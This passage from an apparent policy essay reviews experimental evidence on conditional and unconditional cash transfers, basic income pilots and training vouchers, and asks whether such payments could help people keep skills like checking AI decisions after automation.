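The unconditional payments may not have been entirely unconditional in practice. In later interviews, only one of fifteen girls in that group said she had feared losing money if she missed school, but many had friends in the conditional group and knew that the programme was meant to support education. The experiment may therefore have compared conditional payments with something closer to cash labelled as support for education, and unlabelled cash might have done even less for schooling.

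*Cash and change* (Reimão, 2019) re-analysed the experiment. Running the original code on the researchers' cleaned data gave nearly the same results throughout. Reimão could rebuild the analysis from raw data only for the household surveys, and again found the effects on marriage and pregnancy. The raw data from the school surveys and test scores were not available, so nobody outside the original team has checked the learning results as thoroughly.

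### Two years after the payments stopped

*When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) reports a 2012 follow-up that replaced the school tests with practical tasks, such as following instructions for applying fertiliser, giving the right change and working out the profit on a trade. Among the girls who had been in school at the start, neither paid group did clearly better overall than the unpaid girls. The unconditional group did better only at sending a text message. Neither paid group had completed detectably more years of school, though the researchers could not rule out some lasting benefit.

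Much of the money did nothing to raise primary school completion, since 88 percent of the girls who received no payments finished anyway. The effects of unconditional cash on marriage and pregnancy also faded. Rates of both rose sharply among the girls who had received it as soon as the payments ended, and within two years they had caught up with the rates among the other girls.

Conditional cash had more lasting effects on a separate group of girls who had left school before the programme began. About 61 percent of those offered payments said they had gone back, compared with 17 percent of those not offered them. Two years after the payments stopped, the girls who had been offered them had completed 0.6 more years of school on average, were less likely to be married and had fewer children. But they earned no more, and their small advantage on the practical tasks could easily have been due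 to chance. All the payments to this group were conditional, so the results can't show whether unconditional cash would have brought as many girls back.

Baird and colleagues argue that a temporary payment has lasting effects only if it builds a stock of something useful, such as skill or savings. On this view, paying someone to overcome an obstacle can work even if the payments later stop. A girl who goes back to school and learns to read, for example, will probably keep reading. But the skill of checking work fades without practice, so payments to maintain it would probably have to continue for as long as society wanted the skill.

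### Morocco's labelled transfer

The condition clearly improved schooling in Malawi, but in Morocco's Tayssir programme, adding a condition to a transfer labelled as support for education brought no further improvement. About 10 percent of pupils in comparison schools dropped out over two years. The labelled transfer cut this rate by 7.6 percentage points, according to *Cash Transfers for Education in Morocco*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that worked on the trial. The dropout rate was slightly higher in schools with the conditional transfer than in schools with the labelled transfer.

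One reason is that families rarely lost money under the condition. They lost a month's allowance if a child missed school more than four times that month, but enrolled Moroccan children attended about 95 percent of the time, so most parents in the conditional group never saw the rule applied. A condition can do little to change behaviour if nearly everyone would meet it anyway or if nobody knows about it.

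The label seems to have worked because, as Benhassine and colleagues suggest, parents took the programme as a sign from the government that schooling mattered. In the communities that received transfers, parents came to think that education raised earnings more and that their local school was better, though the programme had changed neither. They also became less likely to say that a child had left school because the child didn't want to go.

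But the experiment had no group that received unlabelled cash, so it cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the money. The transfers were small compared with a family's total spending, but they were at least three times what families typically spent on a child's primary schooling, so some parents may have found school easier to afford. Either way, the programme was cheap. Benhassine and colleagues put the cost of an extra year of schooling at about $89 in transfers and $10 in administration.

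More schooling did not reliably mean more learning. The pilot's arithmetic test, which covered only basics, found no clear gain, and the results were worse when the government expanded Tayssir. *Conditional Cash Transfers and the Learning Crisis* compares areas on either side of the eligibility cut-off and follows pupils who had the programme throughout primary school. It finds small and apparently negative effects on the exam at the end of primary school. *Moroccan schools are fuller thanks to cash grants*, the researchers' article for general readers in The African Mirror, puts the fall at 0.12 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gain in English in Malawi.

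They attribute the fall to larger classes with a wider mix of abilities. The transfers brought more children into school, but the programme did not add enough teachers or classrooms for them. The finding means that paying learners can backfire if teaching doesn't expand with demand, though the researchers do not conclude that governments should give up on conditional transfers. Something similar could happen if a government paid radiologists to keep in practice but hospitals did not set aside enough scans for all of them.

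### What reviews of many programmes find

The contrast between Malawi and Morocco could reflect differences in the countries, the pupils or how strictly officials applied the rules. Reviews that combine many studies can help separate these explanations. *Relative effectiveness of conditional and unconditional cash transfers for schooling outcomes* (Baird et al., 2013) combined 35 evaluations. According to a summary of that review in *Unconditional cash transfers and child schooling* (Chong and Lau, 2024), both kinds of transfer raised enrolment and attendance. Conditional programmes had larger effects, especially where officials set and enforced strict conditions, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

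Chong and Lau combined 38 studies of 22 unconditional programmes in 18 countries. These programmes also raised enrolment and attendance, but by less than the earlier review found. One possible reason is that some recipients in the earlier studies believed they had to send their children to school. About a quarter of recipients in one Ecuadorian sample and half in a Kenyan programme believed this. When recipients wrongly believe that an unconditional transfer has conditions, a study will underestimate the effect of adding a real one.

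Enrolment rose more among secondary pupils and in countries with lower wages, but Chong and Lau found no sign that larger transfers raised it more. They also found no difference between pilots and established programmes. *Educational Impacts and Cost-Effectiveness of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs in Developing Countries* (García and Saavedra, 2017), which combined 94 studies of 47 conditional programmes, found none either. This slightly eases the worry that short trials understate the effects of permanent income. However, sending a child to school for another year is a much smaller commitment than starting a degree as an adult.

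Most of this evidence concerns getting children into school. García and Saavedra cite a review by Snilstveit and colleagues, which found that conditional transfers had an average effect close to zero on mathematics and language scores. Conditions may not help people learn, or the effect may be small because most programmes never made learning a condition. Of the 19 programmes in an earlier version of García and Saavedra's analysis (Saavedra and García 2013), about two-thirds made payments depend on attendance, typically at least 80 percent of school days. Only about a third added a requirement such as moving up a grade or reaching some level of achievement.

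García and Saavedra found larger effects on some outcomes in programmes that also require achievement. These outcomes were enrolment, attendance, dropout and completion rather than learning, and programmes that require achievement may differ from the rest in other ways. Some more direct evidence comes from a Colombian study, cited by Benhassine and colleagues, in which payments that depended on finishing secondary school improved educational achievement. The case for paying people to pass a test is therefore plausible, but it has much less evidence behind it than the case for paying them to attend.

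### Long-run results from Mexico and Nicaragua

Mexico's PROGRESA has run long enough for researchers to look for benefits of schooling that take years to appear. Baird and colleagues cite a study by Parker and Vogl in which childhood exposure to the programme added 1.3 years of schooling for both sexes, but employment and earnings rose significantly only among women. Behrman, Parker and Todd had earlier found no effect on mathematics or language test scores.

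Results from Nicaragua were more encouraging. Boys who were in the conditional programme between the ages of 9 and 12 had more schooling ten years later than boys who joined at other ages, and had learned substantially more. Girls in a companion study gained no extra schooling, but had fewer children and earned more. Neither study included a group that received unconditional transfers, so the boys' learning gains may have come from the money, the condition or both.

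Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of PROGRESA's condition. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how Mexican families decide about school and work. It predicted that unconditional payments would have raised schooling only a fifth as much as conditional ones, at far greater cost per family. De Brauw and Hoddinott studied an administrative failure that made the payments unconditional in practice for some households. They found that the condition made no difference to whether children attended primary school, but a significant difference to whether they went on to secondary school.

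An experiment in Burkina Faso found no significant difference overall between conditional and unconditional cash. Akresh and colleagues argue that the condition still helped girls, younger children and less able children, who were less likely to attend school without it. Conditions seem to matter most where families would otherwise choose not to invest in education. A skill that employers have stopped paying for is an extreme case, so the school evidence favours using conditions to preserve such skills more than the averages suggest.

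### Unconditional income and high school in New Jersey

Children in rich countries usually attend school without being paid, so the question there is more often whether they finish. Early evidence came from an experiment with a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. *Digest of the Social Experiments* (Greenberg and Shroder, 1991) summarises the trial, which ran from 1968 to 1972 in three New Jersey cities and in Scranton, Pennsylvania. It offered 725 low-income families one of eight combinations of guarantee and tax rate, and compared them with 632 families who received no offer.

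The payments had no schooling requirement, but teenagers under the medium-generosity plans were 25 to 50 percent more likely to complete high school than similar teenagers in the comparison group. This is good evidence that money alone can sometimes keep people in education.

Teenagers were less likely to finish school when the guaranteed income was higher, and more likely to finish when the plan withdrew more of each extra dollar of earnings. Money alone doesn't easily explain this, because a higher guarantee should have helped more if poverty had been the only obstacle. The high withdrawal rate may have kept more teenagers in school by making jobs less worthwhile, and teenagers in the experiment did earn less. The same incentive could harm experts whose skill depends on paid work, because it would discourage the work that gives them practice.

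The trial also had serious flaws. The researchers steered many of the poorest families into the least generous plans or the comparison group, so the groups differed from the start. In 1969 New Jersey started paying welfare to two-parent families, and for a time its benefits were higher than those of the experiment's least generous plans. The summary includes no results from tests of what the teenagers had learned.

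### From schoolchildren to experts

All these programmes paid for attendance, which is easy to verify because schools already keep registers. When the Malawi researchers made surprise visits, the registers matched the pupils present in every school but one, and the researchers stopped the visits, which were expensive. Baird and colleagues cite a survey of ten conditional programmes in which administration typically made up 8 percent of the total cost. No hospital keeps a comparable register of the errors its radiologists could catch without software, so a government would have to pay to test them.

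That need not make testing unaffordable, because an expert's time is expensive too. Spending $200 on a test would make no sense for a Malawian schoolgirl who receives $5 a month, but it would add only 4 percent to the cost of paying an accountant $5,000 a year to stay in practice. The larger payment is probably necessary. Few of the children in the Moroccan study worked for pay outside the home, so an extra day at school cost most families little in lost wages, whereas an accountant who gives up a day a week to check books by hand loses a fifth of a salary. The finding that small conditional payments work as well as large ones is unlikely to hold when people give up that much income.

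Schools also give the pupils who attend a teacher, a curriculum and classmates at roughly the same level. Even so, extra attendance produced modest learning in Malawi and apparently less in Morocco's expanded programme. An expert maintaining an obsolete skill would often have no such institution to attend.

The Malawian dropouts are a reason to be careful about which payment a government makes conditional. A retired radiologist with a pension who fails a test loses a bonus, but a laid-off claims clerk might lose the rent money. Conditions are much easier to defend on an extra payment than on the income people live on, especially when some recipients would fail or refuse whatever the government offered.

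Labelling the payment with its purpose would be cheaper than either a test or an enforced condition. But a label is less likely to work on specialists than on Moroccan parents, who seem to have learned from it that school was worth more than they had thought. A radiologist, for example, already knows what hospitals pay for reading scans unaided. But a former benefits clerk may not know that the neighbours could use help with their letters, and the programme could at least mention this in a note with the monthly payment.

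## How adults use unconditional cash

When a former benefits clerk receives an unconditional monthly payment, nobody checks whether she attends classes. Supporters of unconditional income expect that some people will study anyway once they can afford to. Several experiments have given adults money without telling them how to use it and recorded what they did. The largest American experiment began partly as a response to automation. Its director, Elizabeth Rhodes, says in Onello's *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?* that Sam Altman originally wanted to find ways to mitigate job losses from AI.

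### Three years of $1,000 a month

The OpenResearch study recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in ten Texas counties, including the Dallas area, and nine Illinois counties, including the Chicago area. Their household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $29,900. At first everyone received $50 a month so that the researchers could see who would drop out early. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. Nobody had to answer surveys to keep the money, but 96 percent completed the last main one.

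*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) reports the most recent results. It combines surveys with employers' payroll records, college enrolment records and time diaries that participants filled in on their phones.

Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, which averaged 30 hours, counting people without jobs as working zero. The number who stopped working altogether is less certain. Employment was 2.3 percentage points lower in the surveys and 6.6 points lower in the payroll records, and Vivalt and colleagues prefer a combined estimate of 4.1 points. Payroll records miss some freelance and gig work, but the surveys showed no sign that recipients were moving into it.

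Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The study ruled out even small changes in the time they spent on "self improvement", which is probably the category closest to practising a skill without pay.

The cash did not clearly increase enrollment in post-secondary education either. About 15 percent of the comparison group were enrolled during the study. The rate among recipients was about 1 percentage point higher, which could easily be chance, and they completed no more degrees than the comparison group.

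In OpenResearch's *Education & Job Training*, the main measure of participation combines all three years, giving the later ones more weight. It rose by only about 1 point from 22 percent, which again could be chance. The final year looks more encouraging, with recipients 3.3 points more likely to have pursued education or job training, a rise of 14 percent, but that figure covers only one year. Recipients were also 6 points more likely to be planning further education, though this is even weaker evidence because people often plan courses they never take.

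Recipients also spent $44 more a month on what the paper calls human capital. That category includes education, but also health care, childcare and other spending on children, so the increase doesn't show that they bought more training.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght predicted that a secure income would let people accept lower-paid work that teaches them more. Some recipients did roughly this. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes Lisa, who took an entry-level job for its room to advance, although it paid too little to live on. Two years later, she was earning close to six figures. Another recipient, Tara, lived on the payments during a year-long training programme with a stipend of $300 to $600 a month, then found a full-time job at a multinational company.

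Such cases were too rare to change the averages, or were offset by others. In the comparison group, 53 percent of people with jobs had an employer who offered training, and the payments did not change this share. Recipients were no more likely to say that their job suited their experience and skills. Vivalt and colleagues measured 35 aspects of job quality and found no overall improvement, and they could rule out a rise in average pay of more than 58 cents an hour.

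Recipients became more interested in running a business. In the comparison group, 58 percent had an idea for one, and the share was 4 percentage points higher among recipients. But recipients were no more likely to have started a business, although the study could have missed an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. Starting a business could keep a skill in use, for instance if a laid-off translator began checking machine translations for private clients. Most of the businesses participants described were of a different kind, such as screen-printing T-shirts.

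Before the results came out, specialists surveyed by the researchers predicted, on average, larger gains in education and hourly wages than the study found. Some of the learning may have happened elsewhere in the household. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lived with recipients were significantly more likely to take part in education or training, but that recipients' partners were less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job.

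### What people in their twenties did

An average over all ages could hide a group of young people who used the money to study. Vivalt and colleagues planned the comparison by age before they had the results, because younger people have longer to benefit from a qualification, but they classed it as exploratory. The work figures in this table come from the surveys, and the second column gives averages for comparison participants of all ages.

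| Outcome | Average in the comparison group | Effect, all ages | Effect, under 30 | Effect, 30 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 74% | −2 points | −5 points | +1 point |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| In post-secondary education | 15% | +1 point | +2 points | −2 points |
| Hours of study per week | 2.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Years of post-secondary education completed | 0.13 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

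Of the effects in the table, only the fall in working hours for all ages remains significant at the usual 5 percent level after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The correction is needed because a study that tests hundreds of outcomes will produce some striking results by chance. The paper therefore reports a q-value for each result, which is roughly the share of results at least that strong that one should expect to be false alarms. Recipients under 30 seem to have worked less and studied more, but the q-value is 0.13 for their fall in employment and 0.24 for their fall in hours. For their increase in study it is 1.00, so there is essentially no evidence of an effect after correction. The same is true of the slight apparent fall in study among older recipients.

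An earlier draft of the paper estimated a larger effect on study. In that draft, younger recipients worked 1.84 fewer hours a week and studied 1.08 hours more. Sherman (2025), in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, used these figures to argue that education had replaced more than half of the work they gave up. In the 2026 revision, they worked 2.15 fewer hours and studied 0.58 hours more, so education replaced only about a quarter. Sherman also acknowledged that the people who worked less were not necessarily the ones who studied more.

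Money may still help some young people stay in education. Sherman cites a 1984 study by Steven Venti of people aged 16 to 21, in which income support raised the chance of school enrolment by 8.8 percentage points and lowered the chance of working by 12.6 percentage points. In the New Jersey experiment, more teenagers also finished high school under some of the plans. But people of that age are choosing between a first job and more schooling, which is very different from the choice facing a 45-year-old accountant who wants to stay able to check books by hand.

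Sherman's tentative explanation for the older group is that people in their thirties may see college as a last resort after a layoff, so those with a steady payment may feel less need to enrol. They might instead look harder for a job or take job-specific training. If this is right, a basic income could slightly reduce formal retraining among the mid-career workers whose jobs AI replaces.

If the increase among younger recipients is real, the extra 0.58 hours a week comes to about 30 hours a year. The larger payment cost $11,400 a year more per person than the smaller one, or about $380 for each extra hour of study. The European recommendation also uses 30 hours of training a year as its example for a learning account. Such an account would presumably cost far less, but the cash also paid for food, rent and free time.

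About a fifth of the participants had a bachelor's degree. Graduates who received the cash worked only 0.2 hours a week less than other graduates, while recipients without degrees worked 2.1 hours less than others without degrees. Experts who learn by doing their jobs would lose little practice if they behaved like these graduates. But the study included only about 600 graduates, so the true reduction in their work could have been more than two hours a week.

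### Finland, Germany and Stockton

Experiments elsewhere varied the size of the payment, the people who received it and what it replaced.

| Experiment | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group | Work | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | Others on the same unemployment benefits | No clear change in the first year; about six more days of work in the second | Not a main outcome; use of employment services stayed high |
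| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had low to middle incomes | €1,200 a month for three years | About 1,580 similar people | No clear change; both groups averaged about 40 hours a week | Recipients were more likely to enrol in further education |
| Stockton, California, 2019–21 | 125 adults from neighbourhoods with incomes at or below the city's median | $500 a month for two years | About 200 similar people | After a year, full-time work had risen by 12 points among recipients and 5 in the comparison group | Not a main outcome; some recipients described finishing courses |

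Unlike the other experiments, Finland's mainly shows what happens when a government removes conditions from a payment people already receive. *Universal Basic Income* (2019) describes a payment of €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, which replaced unemployment benefits of about the same size. Most recipients therefore had little more money than before, but they no longer had to look for work to receive the payment, and they could keep it if they found a job.

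Removing the conditions on basic benefits in Finland made surprisingly little difference. Recipients did not give up on finding work, and they kept using employment services at a high rate although nobody required them to. The small gain in employment in the second year is hard to interpret, because the government tightened the rules for unemployed people in general at the start of 2018, which affected the comparison group more. The results give some support to the view that such conditions achieve little, but they don't show whether a condition would get people to learn something that takes months of effort.

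The German experiment, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, is the most encouraging for supporters of unconditional income. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ran it with economists at the German Institute for Economic Research and published the main results in 2025. Recipients worked as much as the comparison group, but they changed jobs more often and more of them enrolled in further education. This is close to what Van Parijs and Vanderborght predicted. Participants lived alone, so the payment was generous for their needs and they did not have to share it with children or a partner.

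With only 122 recipients, though, a few people can change the result, since an extra 5 percent enrolling in a course would be six people. The courses could also be in any subject. The German finding is a good reason to run a larger trial among people with similar incomes, since the American study found no clear effect among poorer participants.

In Stockton, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28 to 40 percent in the first year, while in the comparison group it rose from 32 to 37 percent. Some recipients said the money let them cut back on casual work long enough to finish a course or internship. The second year coincided with the pandemic, when, according to West and Castro, unstable incomes forced people to choose between avoiding the virus and paying for basic needs or health care. That year's results are therefore a poor guide to how people would use the money in ordinary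 times.

Reviews that combine many American pilots have not found that recipients generally leave work. Corinth and Mayhew counted 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, and on average the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further, concluding from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, but it also draws on participants' own reports and on pilots that did not assign payments at random.

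Employment among recipients in the OpenResearch study rose from 58 to 72 percent, but it also rose from 59 to 74 percent in the comparison group, which received only $50 a month, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. In a pilot without a comparison group, the recipients' gain could have been mistaken for an effect of the cash.

The same caution applies to training. Hashash and colleagues report that cash more than doubled applications for education or training among young parents in Baltimore. This is promising, but applicants may not go on to gain a skill, and many new parents are reconsidering what work to do. None of the trials described here chose people because AI had taken over their work.

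### Why a permanent income might work differently

A payment that will soon end discourages people from starting long courses, but it also gives them a reason to hurry back to work. In the OpenResearch study, the employment gap between recipients and the comparison group grew for most of the programme, then narrowed towards the end, when recipients were taking more steps to find jobs. People receiving a permanent payment might therefore work less than participants did in the pilots, whether or not they used the time to learn.

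Recipients in Vivalt and colleagues' trial used nearly all of the extra $950 a month as it came, either by buying more or by working less. Economists usually predict that people will spread temporary income over the rest of their lives. Under assumptions the paper borrows from research on lottery winners, a 30-year-old should save about 90 percent of the money. The result suggests that recipients treated the payment much like ordinary income, so a three-year trial may be a better guide to everyday choices under a UBI than the theory implies.

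Very short pilots can also make temporary effects look lasting. Recipients in the OpenResearch study reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second. A twelve-month pilot would have missed this decline, and it could also miss people losing interest in evening classes after the first year.

Low-income samples are a more serious problem for questions about expertise. In research on lottery winners, people with higher incomes cut back their work more after receiving money, and Vivalt and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern even within their fairly poor sample. A well-paid auditor might use a basic income to go part-time, which would leave more time to study but give less practice at work, so the effect on skill could go either way. UChicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024) notes that the study also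 provides no evidence about older adults, who include most of the people with decades of experience to lose. A basic income would probably raise taxes on high earners, which none of the pilots did.

A pilot is also too small to change prices or wages. A thousand recipients spread across nineteen counties can't drive up rents or fill every local college. If everyone received the money, employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work, while firms that offer good training might find applicants willing to accept less. Colleges might raise their fees or become as crowded as Morocco's schools. Vivalt and colleagues say understanding such effects would require further research.

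Finally, recipients could leave a job with a fair chance of finding another. Wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly during the study, so someone who took a year out to train could expect employers to want their new skills. If AI left far fewer jobs, people would lose less in wages by studying, but their studies would also add less to their later pay. More people might study for pleasure, but they would have no particular reason to learn to audit benefit decisions rather than learn a language or a musical instrument.

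The fall in earnings and work was larger in Texas, where employment was growing much faster than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people may leave a job more readily when they think they could soon find another. But Texas also had lower living costs and less generous benefits, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. If their explanation is right, people in an economy with few vacancies would hold on to their jobs, and a basic income would do less to draw experts away from the work that keeps them in practice.

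## Cash and training vouchers tested by experiment

The recent trials gave people cash alone, so they can't show whether the same people would have learned more with money reserved for training. The older Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment tested both. It began in Seattle in 1970 and in Denver a year later, and enrolled about 4,800 low- and middle-income families. Like the New Jersey trial, it tested a negative income tax, but it also offered some families help with training. Hall (1980), in *The Counseling and Training Subsidy Treatments*, explains that the training was meant to limit the fall in work that the cash was expected to cause.

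### Who was offered what

The researchers used separate lotteries to assign the cash and the training to families, which produced four groups. Greenberg and Shroder give the number of families in each group.

| | No training offer | Training offer |
|---|---|---|
| No cash offer | 1,041 | 1,012 |
| Cash offer | 946 | 1,801 |

The cash payments came in eleven versions, which guaranteed a family an income between 95 and 140 percent of the poverty line for three or five years. The payment initially fell by 50 to 80 cents for each dollar the family earned. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) gives an example in 2013 dollars. If a family of four had a guarantee of $22,200 and lost 50 cents per dollar earned, earning $10,000 would reduce its payment by $5,000 and leave it with a total of $27,200.

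All three versions of the training offer included voluntary career counselling at a community college, where counsellors gave information without pushing anyone towards a particular course. One group got only the counselling, a second also got vouchers for 50 percent of the direct costs of a course, and a third got vouchers for 100 percent. These costs included tuition, books, transport and child care. *Policy Lessons from Three Labor Market Experiments* (Burtless and Haveman, 1984) reports that people could choose any education or training at least loosely related to their job prospects.

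Like learning accounts, the vouchers did not pay for the learner's time. But families who were also offered cash could use it while they studied, so the experiment came close to testing the combination of basic income and free training that Van Parijs recommends.

### What people did with the cash

In the second year, husbands with the cash offer worked 9 percent fewer hours than husbands without it. Wives worked 21 percent fewer and single mothers 14 percent fewer. Burtless and Haveman report that single mothers on the five-year plans cut their hours by more in the last two years, perhaps by 28 to 32 percent. Some recipients under-reported their earnings, but Greenberg and Shroder do not think this changes the conclusion.

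Most of the reduction came from longer spells without a job, not from shorter working weeks. This matters for expertise because someone who is out of work for six months may get none of the regular practice that a four-day week still provides.

Young people in these families also worked much less, but there was no evidence that they attended school more. This differs from the results in New Jersey and in a similar experiment in Gary, Indiana, where some teenagers were more likely to stay in education.

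### What people did with the vouchers

The vouchers did get adults to study, and more people used them when they covered the full cost.

| | Used the 50 percent voucher | Used the 100 percent voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of two-parent families | About one-fifth | Over one-third |
| Single mothers | About one-third | Nearly one-half |

Much of the voucher money paid for schooling that people would have gotten anyway. Burtless and Haveman estimated that the full voucher added about half an academic quarter of schooling for men and between one and one and a half quarters for women, averaged over everyone offered it. If all the extra schooling among men came from the roughly one-third who used the voucher, those men gained an average of about one and a half quarters each, or half an academic year.

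Greenberg and Shroder's figures are lower, at 0.11 to 0.27 years for husbands, wives and single mothers. Even the highest is less than one academic quarter, which is a third of an academic year. They also report that the half-price voucher clearly raised schooling only among single mothers, and that counselling alone did not clearly raise it for any group.

Lowering the price of education made adults study more, as the case for conditional payments predicts, but the average increase was small. Most of the subsidies went to academic programmes, such as those at community colleges, rather than to technical training.

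### No gain in earnings

People offered the voucher at first earned less and were less likely to have a job than people not offered it, as one would expect if they were studying. But their earnings never rose consistently above the comparison group's in Burtless and Haveman's six years of data, although most had finished their courses well before the end of that period. Hall had earlier found no sign of a later benefit from greater skill, but warned that firm conclusions would require more data.

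Among husbands who had been unemployed or had family incomes below $5,000, those offered only counselling earned $1,600 to $1,700 less than those without the offer in the year after the five-year experiment. Wives who had jobs before the experiment earned $500 to $650 less under each of the three training offers.

The researchers thought the counsellors' neutrality led some people to start overambitious academic courses that they either did not finish or could not use at work. This explanation is plausible for people with vouchers, but it doesn't easily explain the losses among husbands who had only counselling, because counselling alone did not clearly increase schooling. The researchers had no interviews with participants or counsellors that could settle the matter. They also compared many subgroups, so some of the larger losses may be due to chance.

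Burtless and Haveman offer other explanations. The extra schooling was brief and had little to do with the available jobs. People also gave up work experience to study when jobs were scarce and experience may have been worth more than another course. The scarcity of jobs probably explains more in Seattle, which had a serious recession, than in Denver, which the researchers added because its unemployment was low. Greenberg and Shroder note that other studies from the 1970s also found very low returns to schooling, so the same vouchers might have paid off better in another decade.

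The extra schooling was too brief to support a firm conclusion about how well adults choose.

### Four decades later

Price and Song traced about 45 percent of the adults from families with at least two children through American social security records up to 2013. People offered training earned an average of $12 a year less than people who were not, in 2013 dollars. The margin of error runs from an annual loss of about $1,570 to a gain of about $1,550.

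That range is consistent with an ordinary return to education. If a full year of schooling raised pay by 8 percent, a third of a year would add about $630 to the group's average earnings of $23,700. The estimate also averages people who had vouchers with people who had only counselling, which would make a benefit from the vouchers harder to detect. The follow-up therefore rules out a large lasting gain from the training offer, but not a modest one.

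The cash had clearer long-term effects. After the experiment, adults who had been offered it earned about $1,800 a year less than others, a difference of 7.4 percent. Most of the gap appeared between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that they retired earlier. Earnings did not clearly differ in the first two years after the payments stopped, so a trial that stops collecting data soon after the last payment could miss this effect.

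Price and Song estimate that each extra dollar of government benefits reduced lifetime earnings by $3.04, a larger loss than savings from the payments could easily explain. The Seattle results also call for caution, because the families offered cash there had been earning less before the experiment began. The estimates for Denver alone are similar but less precise.

The abstract of *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2018) suggests that occupational changes may have driven the loss, though an earlier version (Price and Song, 2017) found no clear effect on whether people changed occupation. According to the paper's online appendix (Price and Song, 2025), after the payments ended, people who had been on the three-year plans worked in occupations that required somewhat less reasoning, mathematics and language, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Their jobs also involved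 more repetitive work.

The change occurred mainly among people who had previously been out of work or earned less than one and a half times the minimum wage. Among better-paid participants, it was too small to distinguish from chance. These figures describe typical jobs in an occupation, not the participants' own abilities. Still, they are a reason to worry that time away from work can lead people into jobs that give them less practice at thinking through difficult problems.

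### Whether cash and vouchers worked better together

Families offered both could spend the voucher on fees and the cash on living costs, so the combination might have produced more learning than the sum of the two separate effects. Researchers could test this because the experiment also included families offered only the voucher or only the cash.

There is little published evidence on how the cash and training offers interacted. Greenberg and Shroder report that the effects of the training offers on wages and earnings "appear to be independent" of the cash. This does not show whether cash helped people use their vouchers or finish their courses. Price and Song estimate the effects of cash and training separately, with no interaction term.

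A detailed comparison would have been difficult because the 1,801 families with both offers were spread over 33 combinations of cash plan and training offer, or about 55 families per combination. Grouping all the cash plans together would give a better test, though it would hide any differences between the effects of generous and modest payments. The present evidence doesn't establish whether a basic income makes training vouchers more effective.

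### Free choice and guided choice

Burtless and Haveman conclude that low-income adults were no better at choosing their own training than the officials who ran existing programmes, at least when jobs were scarce. But the experiment had no group for whom officials chose the training, so this conclusion rests on comparing its results with the record of other programmes.

The United States later tested the question more directly in the Individual Training Account experiment. In the early 2000s, researchers randomly assigned jobseekers who qualified for a training account to one of three versions of it. In the least structured version, jobseekers saw a counsellor only if they asked to. In the middle version, they had to attend counselling but made the final choice of training. In the most structured version, counsellors were supposed to steer them towards training with a high return and could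 refuse a poor choice.

In practice, counsellors were reluctant to overrule anyone, so the experiment mostly compared different amounts of advice, rather than free choice with official control. The most structured version also allowed larger awards, so any advantage it had could have come from the money as well as the guidance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for letting officials choose people's courses.

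A Swiss trial sent training vouchers, with very little guidance, to a random sample of adults. Guido Schwerdt and colleagues reported in 2012 that the vouchers had no clear average effect on earnings or employment a year later. Most recipients never used them. Adults with little education seemed to benefit most from the courses but were the least likely to redeem a voucher. Vouchers for learning to check AI decisions could also go unused by these adults.

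Longer and more personal support has had better results. Oreopoulos, Riddell and Ryan (2025) followed long-term welfare recipients in Canada who could all receive a temporary earnings subsidy. A randomly chosen group was also offered intensive employment support for up to three years, which raised annual earnings by 20 to 27 percent over the next 20 years. This suggests that help which continues after someone starts work can matter a great deal. The support was designed to help people find and keep good jobs, including by addressing psychological and social barriers, so the study does not show that a counsellor can pick the right training course.

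Supervised work also helped some people. In the National Supported Work Demonstration, which Burtless and Haveman review, American programmes offered randomly selected applicants about a year of work in small crews, with close supervision and gradually rising demands. The work helped long-term welfare recipients who were women the most and also helped former drug addicts, but it had no lasting benefit for young school dropouts. The programme was closer to an apprenticeship than to a voucher, although it taught basic work habits rather than specialist judgement.

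A voucher can deter employers. In Dayton, Ohio, a random group of jobseekers received vouchers that entitled an employer to a wage subsidy of up to $4,500 over two years. They were significantly less likely to find a job during the search period than jobseekers without vouchers, perhaps because employers took the voucher as a sign that something was wrong with the applicant. A government that wants firms to train more beginners might do better to pay the firms directly than to have applicants present vouchers.

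### Income support tied to training

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by foreign competition, can pay for training courses and provide income support. Workers generally have to enrol in training to keep receiving income support after their unemployment insurance runs out. This support helps them meet living expenses while they train, which a training voucher does not.

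No experiment has randomly assigned workers to the programme, and the best-known studies have conflicting results. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed workers, partly because they spent so long in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient government investigators, who approved more applications, with workers whose cases went to stricter ones. Those with lenient investigators earned considerably more over the next ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

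Hyman's comparison is more convincing because it depends less on finding workers who are alike in every relevant way. But approved workers got both training and income support, so neither study can separate their effects. The fading advantage is also a reason to doubt that a single period of retraining can maintain a skill for decades.

### What earnings leave out

All these studies judge training mainly by earnings or employment, which can miss expertise that mostly benefits other people.

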